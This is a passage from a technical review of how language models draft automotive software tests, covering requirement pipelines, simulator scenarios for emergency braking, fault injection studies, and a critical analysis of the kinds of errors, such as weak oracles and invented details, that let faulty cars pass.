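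### Listing the logical steps first

In their thesis at Volvo Cars, Pan and Zhao split the task into two phases. A model first turns the requirement into a list of logical steps in plain words. A search then finds candidate signals and ready-made functions for each step, GPT-4o chooses among them, and an ordinary program writes the file for the test tool. GPT-4o is told not to introduce new names, and the program stops with an error if a signal is missing from the catalogue.

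Their door lock example has invented names but the structure of a real test. The requirement is that the system deactivates the rear door locks on request if a sensor status is active and the car is standing still. The logical steps are roughly these:

1. Activate the driving mode.
2. Set the status of the rear-left lock to "Active".
3. Check that this status is "Active" within 8 seconds.
4. Request that the locks deactivate.
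5. Check for "Deactivated" within 2 seconds.

A reviewer can find several weaknesses in these five lines. No step sets the speed to zero, unless the function behind the first step does so. The test prepares only the left lock, although the requirement covers the rear locks in general. Step 3 checks a value that the test has just set, so it confirms only that the test bench works. These weaknesses would be much harder to see in the finished file, among the network names, settings and formatting.

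Pan and Zhao tested two kinds of added context on 24 requirements, each written in a short and a detailed version. The first was material retrieved from the company's data. The second was a "skill", a short rule that a model had derived from earlier mistakes, with an example of good and bad output. They scored each draft partly with fixed rules and partly with a language model as judge.

| Added context | Drafts that passed | Reference steps covered | Reference signals covered |
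|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 35% | 70% |
| One skill | 53.2% | 42% | 67% |
| Retrieval | 46.8% | 38% | 73% |
| Both | 70.2% | 46% | 64% |

Much of the rise from 20.8% to 70.2% comes from how the drafts were scored. A draft received zero if it broke any of four formal rules. One rule prescribes the wording of steps that set a signal. Another requires every such step to have a later check of the same signal, like step 3 above. Without added context, 77% of the drafts broke a rule, and with both kinds of context, only 21% did. It is useful that the model followed the rules more often, but following them does not make a test better at finding faults.

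Signal coverage is more worrying, because it was lowest with both kinds of context. It also fell in a further trial with 39 requirements, where using five skills instead of none raised the score for the logic of the steps by 6 percentage points but lowered signal coverage by 3. Pan and Zhao suspect that the skills changed the wording of the steps, so the search, which relies on wording, found signals that were less suitable. A change that improves one phase can therefore make the next one worse. No engineers confirmed the judge's scores, so these figures are useful only for comparing the set-ups.

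They also trained Llama 3.3 70B further on the company's own tests. On 94 new scenarios, all of its outputs then had a valid format, compared with 93% for GPT-4o without examples. But the number of steps matched the reference in only 12% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-4o with three examples. A different number of steps isn't always wrong, since one step can combine several others. Even so, the model learned the format of a test better than how to turn a requirement into test steps.

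### Grouping requirements that belong together

*Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (CairoMotive, June 2026) describes a pipeline that groups related requirements so that it can also draft integration tests, which check how requirements work together.

A small language model first converts the text of each requirement into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The identifiers are left out because neighbouring ones, such as 042 and 043, could cause unrelated requirements to be grouped together. A second program compresses each list to 15 numbers, and a third finds areas where many requirements lie close together. Each of these areas becomes a group, and any remaining requirement joins the nearest group. The number of groups is not fixed in advance. One set of 171 requirements formed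 five groups, and another of 521 formed 38.

A language model then summarises each group. It works through ten requirements at a time and merges up to three partial summaries at once. Three engineers rated these summaries 4.3 out of 5 for keeping numbers such as time limits, compared with 3.4 when the model summarised everything in one go. Each summary is assigned the highest ASIL of any requirement in its group.

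When the model drafts tests for a single requirement, it also receives the summary and related requirements from the same group and the three nearest groups. If there are more than 20 related requirements, the pipeline picks 20 at random. In the set with 171 requirements, the average group has 34, so the random selection may leave out one that matters for the test. In a separate step, the model drafts integration tests for the whole group, and each test must cover at least two requirements.

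The set with 171 requirements describes an automated parking system. Two of them are that warnings get stronger as an object comes closer to the car, and that collision avoidance takes priority over finishing the parking manoeuvre. The integration test places an object in the car's path during a manoeuvre. The system must give the right warning for each distance and stop parking to avoid a collision. A car that warns correctly when standing still and brakes correctly without warnings could pass two separate tests but fail to do both at once.

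The results for all seven sets of requirements are mixed. An overlap error means a test's text resembles another requirement more than its own. Specificity is a combined score that rises with the use of measurable values and precise terms.

| Set | Tests without and with the group step | Requirements in an integration test | Overlap errors without and with context | Specificity without and with context |
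|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 88 → 107 | 67% | 22.3% → 17.0% | 0.292 → 0.366 |
| D2 | 171 → 210 | 85% | 17.2% → 14.6% | 0.384 → 0.434 |
| D3 (parking) | 462 → 609 | 78% | 28.6% → 21.8% | 0.602 → 0.695 |
| D4 | 484 → 582 | 66% | 24.0% → 25.8% | 0.607 → 0.624 |
| D5 | 510 → 587 | 63% | 27.6% → 28.0% | 0.246 → 0.235 |
| D6 | 612 → 633 | 20% | 28.3% → 20.8% | 0.196 → 0.181 |
| D7 | 1,613 → 1,766 | 41% | 22.8% → 17.7% | 0.225 → 0.263 |

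Added context reduced overlap errors in five sets but slightly increased them in D4 and D5. Specificity fell in D5 and D6, and the engineers suggest that dense groups lead the model to use more general wording. The paper calls the improvement consistent across all measures, which is true of the averages but not of every set.

The additional tests are limited evidence of better drafts, because a pipeline with an extra step for integration tests will produce more tests than one without it, and the engineers did not measure whether these tests find more faults. In D6, the step applied to only a fifth of the requirements. Without the group step, the pipeline produced only 510 tests for the 521 requirements in D5, so some requirements apparently had no test of their own. The paper does not name the model that wrote the tests, which makes the results hard to compare with others.

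Grouping requirements by meaning can also miss interactions between functions. An integration test can only combine requirements from the same group, but functions often affect each other even when their requirements use different words. In the child presence function, the climate control has to stay within battery limits. If the battery requirements end up in a group about energy management, the pipeline will not draft a test that combines them with the climate control requirements.

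One reason the engineers give for grouping requirements is that a model cannot read them all at once, which is less true than it used to be. They put a typical project at 500 to more than 5,000 requirements. At roughly 50 tokens each (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads), 5,000 requirements come to 250,000 tokens, and GPT-5 accepts 400,000. A model may still use a long text poorly. In *Req2Road*, GPT-4o-mini missed half of the right signals when it received the whole catalogue. A fair test would compare grouping with giving a current model every requirement, but CairoMotive did not try this.

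### What a wrong intermediate form costs

As models improve, retrieval will probably stay useful for longer than an intermediate form whose only purpose is to guide the model. A decision table or a list of steps organises information that the requirement already contains, and a stronger model may manage without it. The larger models at FOKUS, for instance, followed the LESS grammar even without examples. But no model will have Bosch's wording or Volvo's signal names unless someone supplies them.

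An intermediate form also helps the reviewer, whichever model is used. Five logical steps or a table with four rows take little time to check, and correcting one row is easier than correcting every specification based on it. But the reviewer has to know the notation. Shrestha and colleagues list this as a drawback of LESS, because developers must understand its grammar to write good prompts.

An error in the intermediate form passes into every later step unless someone catches it. If a pipeline has four steps, each of which is right 95% of the time, and no step can repair an earlier mistake, only about 81% of the drafts will be right (0.95 to the fourth power). Pan and Zhao give the logical steps the most weight in their overall score for this reason, since choosing the right signals cannot fix an incoherent plan. The Bosch comparison probably understates the problem, because the purposes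 appear to have come from the existing tests rather than the model.

Such errors are also hard to notice later. The weak decision table in the Bosch appendix, for example, could lead to four well-written specifications that agree with it and all miss a forgotten speed condition. A reviewer who compared each specification with its row in the table would find nothing wrong.

Keeping the original requirement in view helps. Bosch's pipeline gives the model the requirements again for writing the specification, so the model may still include a detail that the purpose left out. A model that drafts a test from the LESS sentence alone cannot recover such a detail. Reviewers also need the original requirement, since they can discover the missing "immediately" only by comparing the finished test with it.

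## How are traffic situations and component faults drafted as tests?

Testers can check the child presence function in a parked car, but a test of automatic emergency braking needs another road user at the right distance and moment. Other safety requirements apply only when a part of the car fails, so the test has to cause the failure first. Traffic tests and fault tests both depend on positions, speeds and times that the requirement only partly specifies.

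### From a description to one simulation run

United Nations Regulation No. 152 sets the approval tests for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. In one of them, a car drives towards a stationary car and must brake by itself. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels between a description like this and a test that a simulator can run.

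| Level | What it contains | Emergency braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A car approaches a stationary car and brakes by itself |
| Abstract | The same description in a form a program can read | Test car: moving; target: car, stationary, same lane |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | Speed 20 to 60 km/h; laden or unladen |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 20 km/h; unladen; target 33.3 m ahead |

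The distance in the last row is calculated from two requirements in the regulation. The car must approach in a straight line for at least 2 seconds before the test begins, and the test must begin at a time to collision of at least 4 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to the target divided by the speed at which the gap closes. At 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, the car covers 11.1 m during a 2-second approach and must still be at least 22.2 m from a stationary target when the test begins, so the approach must start at least 33.3 m from the target. At 60 km/h, the highest speed the regulation lists for this test, that distance is 100 m. If the target is moving, the gap closes at the difference between the two speeds. A car at 60 km/h behind one at 20 km/h has a time to collision of 4 seconds when the gap is 44.4 m.

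Language models can help draft tests at several stages and from several kinds of sources. Zhao and colleagues describe models that reconstruct scenarios from accident reports or crash videos, and others that pick out the most threatening vehicle in recorded traffic. Such sources can reveal dangerous situations that no requirement covers, but a crash report does not include what the function should have done. A test of a requirement has to start from the requirement itself, or from a traffic rule or test protocol that contains the expected result.

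### Braking requirements as simulator settings

Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Are requirements really all you need?*, had GPT-4o turn requirements into a configuration file for the CARLA simulator. The file describes the car's sensors, the starting situation and the checks on the result. The researchers took the requirements for the starting situation and the checks from Regulation No. 152 by hand. They divide requirements into three classes:

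| Class | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Copy a value into a setting | A field of view of 120 degrees |
| Indirect | Convert the value first | 10 frames per second becomes 0.1 seconds between frames |
| Abstract | Combine it with information from elsewhere | A time to collision of 4 seconds becomes a position on a particular road |

The paper gives no success rate for each class. The closest evidence is an experiment that added more and more cameras, each described by three direct requirements, two indirect ones and one abstract one. GPT-4o still handled the direct requirements very well but soon failed on the others. Processing each sensor separately kept the share of passed checks high, but errors in the abstract requirements remained common.

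The researchers reported rates for each part of the file, comparing a simple prompt with one that also contained worked examples.

| Part of the file | Runs per prompt | Checks passed, without → with examples | Fully correct files, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (33 requirements) | 50 | 81% → 99% | 0% → 80% |
| Starting situation, car behind car | 20 | 78% → 95% | 0% → 65% |
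| Starting situation, pedestrian crossing | 20 | 59% → 70% | 0% → 0% |
| Checks on the result | 20 | 84% → 100% | 45% → 100% |

The 80% for sensors is somewhat inflated because the researchers wrote the worked examples for the two requirements that had failed most often in the same set. The share of fully correct files also fell from 80% to 10% when the researchers shuffled the order of the requirements.

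GPT-4o had to set up the starting situation by writing a short program that places the road users on the simulator's map. In the car-behind-car case, it often left out the distance for the two-second approach, or the distance the car needs to get up to speed. The pedestrian case is harder because two movements have to meet at one point, and GPT-4o never got everything right.

The perfect score for the checks on the result needs a closer look. One requirement is that the car should be travelling at 20 km/h when it brakes. The published draft contains this check, shortened here:

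```json
{"sensor": "speed", "begin": "reached_target_speed",
 "operator": "==", "value": 20}
```

Judging by the name of the event, the simulator measures the speed at the moment the car reaches its target speed, so the check can hardly fail. A car that reached 20 km/h and then slowed to 12 km/h before the emergency braking began would pass. The list of available events included the start of braking, which would have been the right moment to measure the speed.

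The same Munich group later automated the step it had done by hand. In *Think Inside the Chunk*, Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's chat model write test scenarios directly from Regulation No. 152, and compared them with 59 scenarios that people had derived from it. The models usually got the structure and wording right but often used the wrong speeds or confused laden with unladen cars. Confusing the load can make the oracle wrong, because the regulation's limits on impact speed depend on it.

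One cause is the layout of the regulation, in which paragraphs refer to others that refer to still others, and tables run across pages. Zolfaghari and colleagues built a retrieval system that follows these references and adds every linked paragraph and table to the prompt. Its average score was 82.99, where the score is mean accuracy minus a deduction for uneven results across scenario types. The next best of the six systems scored 57.94 and used no retrieval, so ordinary retrieval made the drafts worse. The researchers ran each combination only once. Their scoring also accepts numbers up to 5% off, although the regulation allows a test speed to be up to 2 km/h too low but not too high. A draft with 62 km/h instead of 60 could therefore count as correct.

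### Assembling a scenario from prepared parts

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Scenario*, give the model less freedom. It fills in a form with 17 entries, and an ordinary program builds the scenario from fragments that people wrote in advance. The result is a file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that several simulators can read. The process has five steps:

1. The prompt gives the model a list of permitted elements, such as road layouts, weather and manoeuvres, with two finished examples.
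2. The model works through the text phrase by phrase. From "unprotected left turn" it should conclude that there is a junction, that no traffic light protects the turn, and that the turning car has to yield.
3. It compares its answer with the text and the list, and replaces "straight forward", for example, with the listed term "go forward".
4. It repeats the task several times, and the most frequent answer counts.
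5. The program chooses the road and weather, places the vehicles, and joins simple actions into manoeuvres. Overtaking becomes a lane change, an acceleration, another lane change and steady driving.

Cai and colleagues tried this on 92 texts. Testing experts wrote 52 of them, 23 came from a US government list of typical pre-crash situations, and 17 came from the test protocol of C-NCAP, the Chinese programme that rates new cars. Placing the same situation at different points on the simulator's maps produced 368 scenarios.

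With GPT-4, 87.31% of the scenarios ran without an error, and on average 92.3% of the entries in the form were correct. The paper appears to say that only 20.21% of scenarios ran without an error with GPT-3.5, and 5.47% with Yi-34B, an open model. These figures are probably the percentage-point differences from GPT-4, because the paper's combined scores imply rates of about 67% and 83%.

The main result, an 80.3% success rate, is the share of scenarios that ran multiplied by the average share of correct entries. The share of entirely correct scenarios can be lower, and a single wrong entry can spoil a test. GPT-4 chose the correct acceleration, braking or yielding of other road users in only 74% of cases, so at most 74% of the forms can have been entirely correct. In one example, a vehicle cuts in from a lane of standing traffic. A model may generate that vehicle but leave out the queue that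 would have hidden it from view, which makes the test easier than the one described.

Fifteen students rated videos of 23 scenarios and gave them 0.97 out of 1 for matching the text. Their judgment of the overall picture seems more generous than the entry-by-entry comparison. With GPT-4, the method took about 55 seconds per scenario, while four test engineers needed more than ten minutes on average. But the engineers' time includes correcting their files until nearly all of them ran, and the GPT-4 time includes no such correction.

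Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, has the same weakness. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 123 descriptions, 52 of them from UN regulations. The model writes its own code in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios, one component at a time. In the best set-up, 76% of the programs ran. A human evaluator scored these programs 76% on average for matching the description, but only 58% for the objects and their movements. Without examples or instructions on the language, none of the programs ran. Even with this help, five open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run itself, produced working programs in fewer than 2% of cases.

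These rates are lower than Text2Scenario's, but the descriptions differ, and joining tested fragments is easier than writing new code. However, a situation outside the prepared list may have no fragment to represent it.

### Requirements for a part that fails

Suppose a requirement states that if the throttle and brake actuators fail together, the car must slow down in an emergency manoeuvre and switch on its hazard lights. Engineers test this with fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault and observing how the system reacts. ISO 26262 recommends this method during integration testing. The engineer has to decide where the fault occurs, what kind it is, and when it begins. For example, a sensor signal may be delayed, drift from the true value, or stay stuck at a single value.

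*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) uses language models to make the first of these decisions. The model reads a functional safety requirement, which states how the system must stay safe when something goes wrong, and decides whether it concerns a sensor or an actuator. It then receives a list of components where the bench can inject faults and marks one or two of them. For the requirement above, it would mark the throttle and the brake. Its output doesn't include the kind or size of fault, and a test engineer chooses when to inject it.

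The researchers measured both steps against a labelled set of 134 requirements from the group's earlier work. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-L, but here for right and wrong choices instead of shared words. They averaged it over the classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. GPT-4o had the best results:

| Task | Sample | F1 | Correct answers |
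|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or actuator? | 134 requirements (97 sensor, 37 actuator) | 88.0% | 121 of 134 |
| Which of five sensors? | The 97 sensor requirements | 97.5% | 93 of 97 |

A program that always answered "sensor" would get 97 of the 134 right, so the first result is less impressive than it looks. The second result shows that GPT-4o can reliably identify which sensor a requirement is about. Choosing the component is only a small part of a test, and often the easiest because the requirement may name it, though Abboush and colleagues call this generating fault test cases. The scores also don't measure whether the tests reveal weaknesses in the car. A more practical result is that when the relevant sensor was missing from the list, the models mostly marked nothing instead of choosing a wrong one.

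The researchers then ran fault tests on a hardware bench with a real control unit and simulated engine and vehicle dynamics. They recorded one run without faults and compared the faulty runs with it. This comparison shows that a fault has an effect, but it is not enough to judge whether the car responded correctly. If both actuators fail, the car is supposed to behave differently from one without faults, so an engineer has to derive the permitted behaviour from the requirement.

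*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) starts later in the process, with a working traffic scenario and a specification of the fault's type, start time and severity. A language model, Qwen3-14B, rewrites the scenario to include the fault. This automates the programming of a fault test, but someone still has to derive the fault from a safety requirement.

To train the model, Yuan and Kurdahi had it draft scenarios for 600 combinations of traffic situation and fault, then ran the scenarios on a hardware bench. A second model compared videos of these runs with videos of tests that engineers had built by hand. The first model revised each draft until the videos matched closely enough and the fault visibly affected the driving. The researchers then trained the first model further on the corrected drafts and tested it on 200 new combinations. They used two driving systems, one with separate modules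 for perception, planning and control, and one that steers directly from camera images.

| Driving system | Model | Programs that compiled | Of these, ran to the end | Match with the reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Untrained, one attempt | 68% | 81% | 0.45 |
| Separate modules | Trained | 96% | 93% | 0.89 |
| Direct steering | Untrained, one attempt | 71% | 74% | 0.43 |
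| Direct steering | Trained | 94% | 90% | 0.86 |

For the system with separate modules, the share of drafts that compiled and ran rose from 55% to 89%. The rise in the last column is weaker evidence, because the model that scored the match had also guided the corrections used for training. The generated tests ranked the traffic situations similarly to the hand-built ones, which is better evidence. When the cameras lost 10% of their images, the car completed 55% of overtaking manoeuvres in the hand-built tests and 62% in the generated ones. It succeeded at following another vehicle in 94% of the hand-built tests and 92% of the generated ones.

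Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts the preparation for each kind of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Running 1,000 tests on the bench takes 200 hours either way, so a campaign of that size with 20 kinds of fault would take 203 hours instead of 440. The estimate leaves out the time needed to build the training tests by hand and to have an expert review the drafts.

### What an expert still has to check

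**Starting distances.** The example program in Lebioda and colleagues' paper places the target 33.3 m ahead for a test at 20 km/h, but adds no distance for the car to get up to speed. Suppose the car starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s². It reaches 20 km/h after 5 m and is then about 5 seconds from the target, which is more than the required 4. At 60 km/h, the same formula places the target 100 m ahead. The car needs 46 m of that to get up to speed, which leaves only 3.2 seconds. An expert who checked only the slow test would miss the mistake. The expert also has to know whether the distance is measured between the cars' bumpers or their centres, which changes the gap by 4.7 m if both cars are 4.7 m long.

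In the regulation's pedestrian test, the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h and should meet the middle of the car's front. If the pedestrian starts 4 m to the side, they must set off when a car travelling at 20 km/h is 16 m away. If they start one second late, they are still 1.4 m from the middle when the car arrives. A car 1.8 m wide would then miss them even without braking, so a test that checked only for a collision would pass.

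One Text2Scenario draft was about losing control on a wet road, but the file did not set the road's friction, so the simulated car kept its grip. The same omission would distort a braking test. From 60 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in 28 m, while one that can manage only 2.5 m/s² on a slippery road needs 56 m.

Abboush and colleagues include a safety requirement that the car keep at least five metres from the vehicle ahead if the speed signal is uncertain. At 100 km/h, a car covers five metres in 0.18 seconds, so that distance is far too short. A model can mark the right sensor in the requirement without flagging this problem.

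**Time and severity of a fault.** On the hardware bench, a delayed accelerator pedal signal caused unacceptable engine speeds between 175 and 375 seconds into the drive. The system tolerated the fault during the first 120 seconds, so a test that injected it only at the start would have passed. FaultGene may draft faults that are too severe, because during training it could receive feedback to make a fault more severe if the fault had no visible effect. Under some requirements, however, the car must tolerate a small fault without any effect, so an expert has to make sure that the draft still contains the fault the specification asked for. FaultGene also doesn't account for timing on the real hardware when it writes a test, so engineers can find timing effects only by running the test.

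## What errors do the drafts contain?

Some errors in drafted tests do little harm, such as a misspelt signal name that stops the test at once, while others let a dangerous car pass. Automotive studies usually report how many drafts were usable but seldom classify the errors in the rest. Results from other fields can have the same gap. According to the survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), GPT-4 wrote nine out of ten tests correctly from satellite requirements and Mistral-7B only two, but these totals don't show what the models got wrong.

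The following table lists nine types of error. The examples are invented and use the child presence function.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | The climate control must start "within 2 seconds", a limit that no document contains | A correct car that takes 3 seconds fails; if the real limit is 1 second, a slow car passes |
| Omitted condition | The draft leaves out the battery limit | A car that drains its battery passes |
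| Ambiguity settled without asking | The draft treats five minutes as a waiting time, but the requirement meant a deadline | A car that correctly reacts after three minutes fails, and one that reacts too late passes |
| Missing negative or boundary case | No test has the driver respond in time | A car that ignores the driver's response passes |
| Vague oracle | "The climate control works properly" | A faulty car passes if the tester or the test code is lenient |
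| Event and expected result swapped | The test switches on the climate control itself | A car that never switches it on passes |
| Wrong signal | The test reads the temperature setting instead of the cabin temperature | A car set to 22 °C passes with a cabin at 40 °C |
| Lost link between requirements | Separate tests cover the climate control and the emergency call, but none covers both | A car that stops cooling when it makes the call passes |
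| Agreement with faulty code | The car's code waits 50 minutes, and the model copies this into the expected result | The faulty car passes, and a corrected car fails |

Missing cases, vague oracles, swapped events, lost links and copied faults mainly cause false passes, because no check in the test would catch the faulty behaviour. The other four errors can cause either false passes or false failures. For example, if a lane assist draft omits the step that provides clear lane markings, a correct function stays off and fails the test.

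Engineers who do a trial run of new drafts against a working function will notice most of the errors that cause false failures and can fix them. The dangerous errors, which cause false passes, don't disrupt the run, so they make up most of the errors that remain afterward.

### The child presence draft of September 2025

The predecessor of *Req2Road* contains a short scenario with several of these errors. Zyberaj and colleagues had GPT-4o draft it from the climate control requirement, Req_CPDS_04.1, and from Req_CPDS_04.2, which requires the system to return to standby if the driver acknowledges the intervention within 5 minutes. The paper uses the scenario to illustrate a method and does not examine which faults the scenario would catch, so the analysis below goes beyond the paper.

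| Line of the scenario, reworded | What the printed code does |
|---|---|
| Given a child is detected | Sets the child-detected signal to true |
| And the driver does not respond within 5 minutes | Nothing, because no part of the printed code handles this line |
| When the automatic climate control is on | Switches it on |
| And the driver acknowledges within 5 minutes | Waits 60 seconds, then sets the acknowledgment to true |
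| Then the child-detected signal is false | Reads the signal and fails the test if it is still true |

The most serious error is in the third line. Req_CPDS_04.1 requires the car to start the climate control, so that step belongs under Then. Because the draft puts it under When, the test code starts the climate control itself, and a system with no climate control logic could pass.

The timing is also wrong. The only wait in the printed code is 60 seconds, which represents a driver who acknowledges the intervention in time. That value is valid for Req_CPDS_04.2, though far from the limit. But the code never waits for five minutes without a response, the condition central to Req_CPDS_04.1. A car that waited one minute or an hour before starting the climate control would get the same test result as a correct one.

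The last line of the test wrongly checks whether the system still detects a child, instead of whether it returns to standby as Req_CPDS_04.2 requires. A driver can acknowledge a warning while the child is still in the seat, and the detection signal should then arguably stay true.

Of four different cars, the first two are assumed to clear the child-detected signal after the acknowledgment, as the draft expects.

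| Behaviour of the car | Right result | Result of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts the climate control | Fail | Pass |
| Starts it after one minute instead of five | Fail | Pass |
| Clears the child-detected signal but continues to escalate after the acknowledgment | Fail | Pass |
| Returns to standby but still detects the child in the seat | Pass | Fail |

The code compares whole lines of text, and its wording for the acknowledgment differs from the scenario's. If someone ran the two exactly as printed, the code would skip that line too, and the driver would never acknowledge anything.

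The main problem is that the scenario has no check for requirement Req_CPDS_04.1. Two lines are labelled with this identifier, but neither is under Then. A traceability matrix built from these labels would still list the requirement as tested.

Zyberaj and colleagues write that the initial outputs "were manually validated at each stage". The reviewers evidently either checked for things other than a correct oracle, such as valid signal names and code that runs on the platform, or accepted a simplified test for a demonstration. Either way, a draft described as validated may still have a wrong oracle.

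### What changed in February 2026

*Req2Road*, by Zyberaj and colleagues, contains a new scenario for the same intervention. The event is now the time limit passing without a valid acknowledgment, and the climate control line has moved to Then. A car that never starts the climate control should fail, provided the test code reads the signal instead of setting it. But the line still says that the signal "is set to true", which the September scenario used for an action of the test. A model that writes code from this line has to infer from the line's position under Then that it should read the signal.

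The published simulation log does not show whether the corrected scenario ran. It has the title of the September scenario, and its last line checks that the escalation is no longer active, which is a better check for a return to standby than the child-detected signal. But the log uses the identifier Req_CPDS_04.2, which belongs to a rule about low batteries in the February requirements, so the test that ran seems to follow the older requirements. The log also omits the middle steps, so it is unclear whether the test or the car started the climate control. In the test on the real car, the test code started it.

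Reusing the identifier is itself a traceability error, because anyone who follows it from the log to the current requirements will conclude that the battery rule has passed a test.

It is also unclear why the scenario improved. Between the two versions, the researchers changed the drafting model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, rewrote the requirements and supplied the full escalation logic. GPT-5 may be better at separating events from results, but the clearer requirements could have had the same effect.

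### Bosch's lane assist example

Milchevski and colleagues describe all the examples in their paper as "synthetically generated and manually reviewed". Their lane assist example illustrates the steps of Bosch's process, but they do not test it against faulty functions, which can be done with pen and paper. The table shows what a correct function would do and what three faulty ones would do, where the programmer of each faulty function forgot one of the three conditions. The first four rows are the paper's decision table, and the last three are the additional cases from its list of test purposes.

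| Source | Speed above 60 km/h | Driver has switched it on | Clear markings | Correct | Ignores speed | Ignores driver | Ignores markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | yes | on | on | on | on |
| Decision table | yes | no | no | off | off | off | off |
| Decision table | no | yes | no | off | off | off | off |
| Decision table | no | no | yes | off | off | off | off |
| Test purposes | no | yes | yes | off | **on** | off | off |
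| Test purposes | yes | no | yes | off | off | **on** | off |
| Test purposes | yes | yes | no | off | off | off | **on** |

All three faulty functions pass the decision table, because every "off" row has at least two unmet conditions. A function that switches on whenever any two conditions hold would also pass. The table would catch only cruder faults, such as a function that checks just the speed. The four test purposes catch all these faults, because each of their "off" cases has exactly one unmet condition.

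The paper calls the decision table equivalent to a flow chart, but the two differ. The chart branches on whether the car is fast enough, then whether the driver has switched the function on, then whether the markings are clear, which gives four paths. Two rows of the table cover the path where the car is too slow, but none covers the path where the first two conditions are met and the markings are unclear. A reviewer could find this gap by matching each row to a path, without thinking about faults.

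Neither the decision table nor the purposes fix the threshold at 60 km/h. The printed specification checks speeds of 65 and 55 km/h. If the threshold is a whole number and the function activates only above it, any threshold from 55 to 64 passes both checks, including nine wrong ones. Tests at 60 and 61 km/h would leave only 60. The purposes make this gap harder to notice because one covers speeds above 60 km/h and another covers speeds below it. None covers exactly 60 km/h, where the function must stay off.

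The specification lowers the speed from 65 to 55 km/h over ten seconds, so the function should leave the "Active" state about halfway through. But the specification gives an expected value only for the end of the ramp. If it also required the tester to note the speed at which the status changed, the same run would show where the threshold lies.

The specification's last step has no expected value. The tester reads out the failure memory, but the step does not require the memory to be empty. The tester then clears it, so a fault recorded during the test could be erased without affecting the result.

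### Details that no requirement supports

In the same specification, the expected status is "Ready" when the driver has switched the function on but the car is too slow. None of the three requirements mentions this status. In a real project, a signal catalogue or another requirement might define it. If nothing does, the status is a hallucination, and a correct function that reports "Standby" would fail the test.

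*Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* distinguishes four kinds of invented detail: numbers, operating conditions, actions that control the car, and named things such as components. An automatic detector flagged 11% to 51% of the drafts the model wrote without added context, depending on the set of requirements. Milchevski and colleagues at Bosch have no comparable figure and list measuring the hallucination rate as future work.

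An invented number is often easier to notice than an invented action or condition. A reviewer can search the requirements for "2 seconds", but a condition such as "with the doors locked" may sound so natural in a child presence test that nobody checks whether the requirements include it. If the function wrongly works only when the doors are locked, a test with that condition will also miss the fault.

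### Ambiguities, "or" conditions and the four corrections in *Req2Road*

In *Req2Road*, 4 of the 36 requirements needed corrections, mostly because of incomplete edge cases and "or" conditions. Zyberaj and colleagues do not describe the four corrections individually, but the published battery rule shows how such a problem can arise.

The function must give priority to low-energy cooling if the traction battery or the 12-volt battery is below a threshold. Another requirement takes precedence if the charge falls below a critical level, but the rule does not specify which battery's charge. The drafted scenario assumes that one critically low battery is enough. That may well be what the engineers meant, but the rule could equally mean that only the traction battery counts. The prompt told the model to ask for clarification if anything was ambiguous, but the scenario contains no question about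 this.

The "or" also needs two tests, one with only the traction battery low and one with only the 12-volt battery low. The condition is true if either or both are low, so a draft whose example values make both low cannot detect a function that monitors only one of them.

Four out of 36 is 11%, but the sample is small. If the 36 requirements were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%. The figure probably looks better than it would in daily work, both because the researchers removed duplicates and inconsistent wording from the requirements beforehand and because they counted whether a scenario could run without modification, not whether its oracle was correct.

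The climate control scenario has one such weak oracle. It expects that "HVAC operation respects battery safety limits" but gives no number or signal. The scenario can still run, because a programmer or a model can put any check behind that line. The code might compare the charge of both batteries with a limit throughout the intervention, check one battery once, or check nothing. The test report would show one passed step in all three cases.

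Some of the failed programs for three combined requirements also used attributes that do not exist, which stops the test and is easy to notice. Others had wrong conditions for ending the escalation, which can go unnoticed if the test ends before the car reaches the step that should fail.

### Valid names for the wrong signals

Pan and Zhao warn that a model without access to company data may write signal names that are plausible but unsupported. Searching the catalogue reveals these names at once, but it does not reveal when a valid name is used in the wrong place, as with the child-detected signal in the September draft.

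Such extra signals can be common, as the small mapping trial in *Req2Road* shows. Vicuna 7B, an old open model, found all four correct signals in a list of 16 but added seven wrong ones. From the full catalogue of 982, it again found all four but added 19 wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini added only four wrong signals but missed two of the correct ones.

A reviewer with the scenario at hand can strike out the 19 entries in Vicuna's list, though this is tedious. But to correct GPT-4o-mini's list, the reviewer has to notice that two signals are missing, without any cue in the list.

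### Missing cases and lost links

In a Volvo Group study, *Intermediate Representations for LLM-Based Test Generation*, tests drafted directly from requirements often left out boundary behaviour, fault handling and specific signal details. The study used 31 requirements for body and cabin electronics, with three runs for each set-up. Using an intermediate representation made the drafts more complete. The researchers judged this from the content of the test scripts and did not run them.

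Volvo's existing tests, which were written by people, also missed fault cases. In one part of the study, the model looked for gaps in these tests. Of the gaps it reported, 87.5% were real, and it found 63.2% of all the known gaps. Of the gaps it identified, 62.5% concerned behaviour under fault conditions. A draft that lacks fault cases may therefore be no worse than the test an engineer would have written. Older tests, which several pipelines give the model as examples, are also a poor guide for fault cases.

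Studies of ordinary software give some idea of which cases models miss. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how many of the relevant boundary values appear in unit tests, which check small pieces of code. The tests included about 93% of the relevant true-or-false values, which the models could read directly from the code. For values that the code did not make obvious, the scores were much lower:

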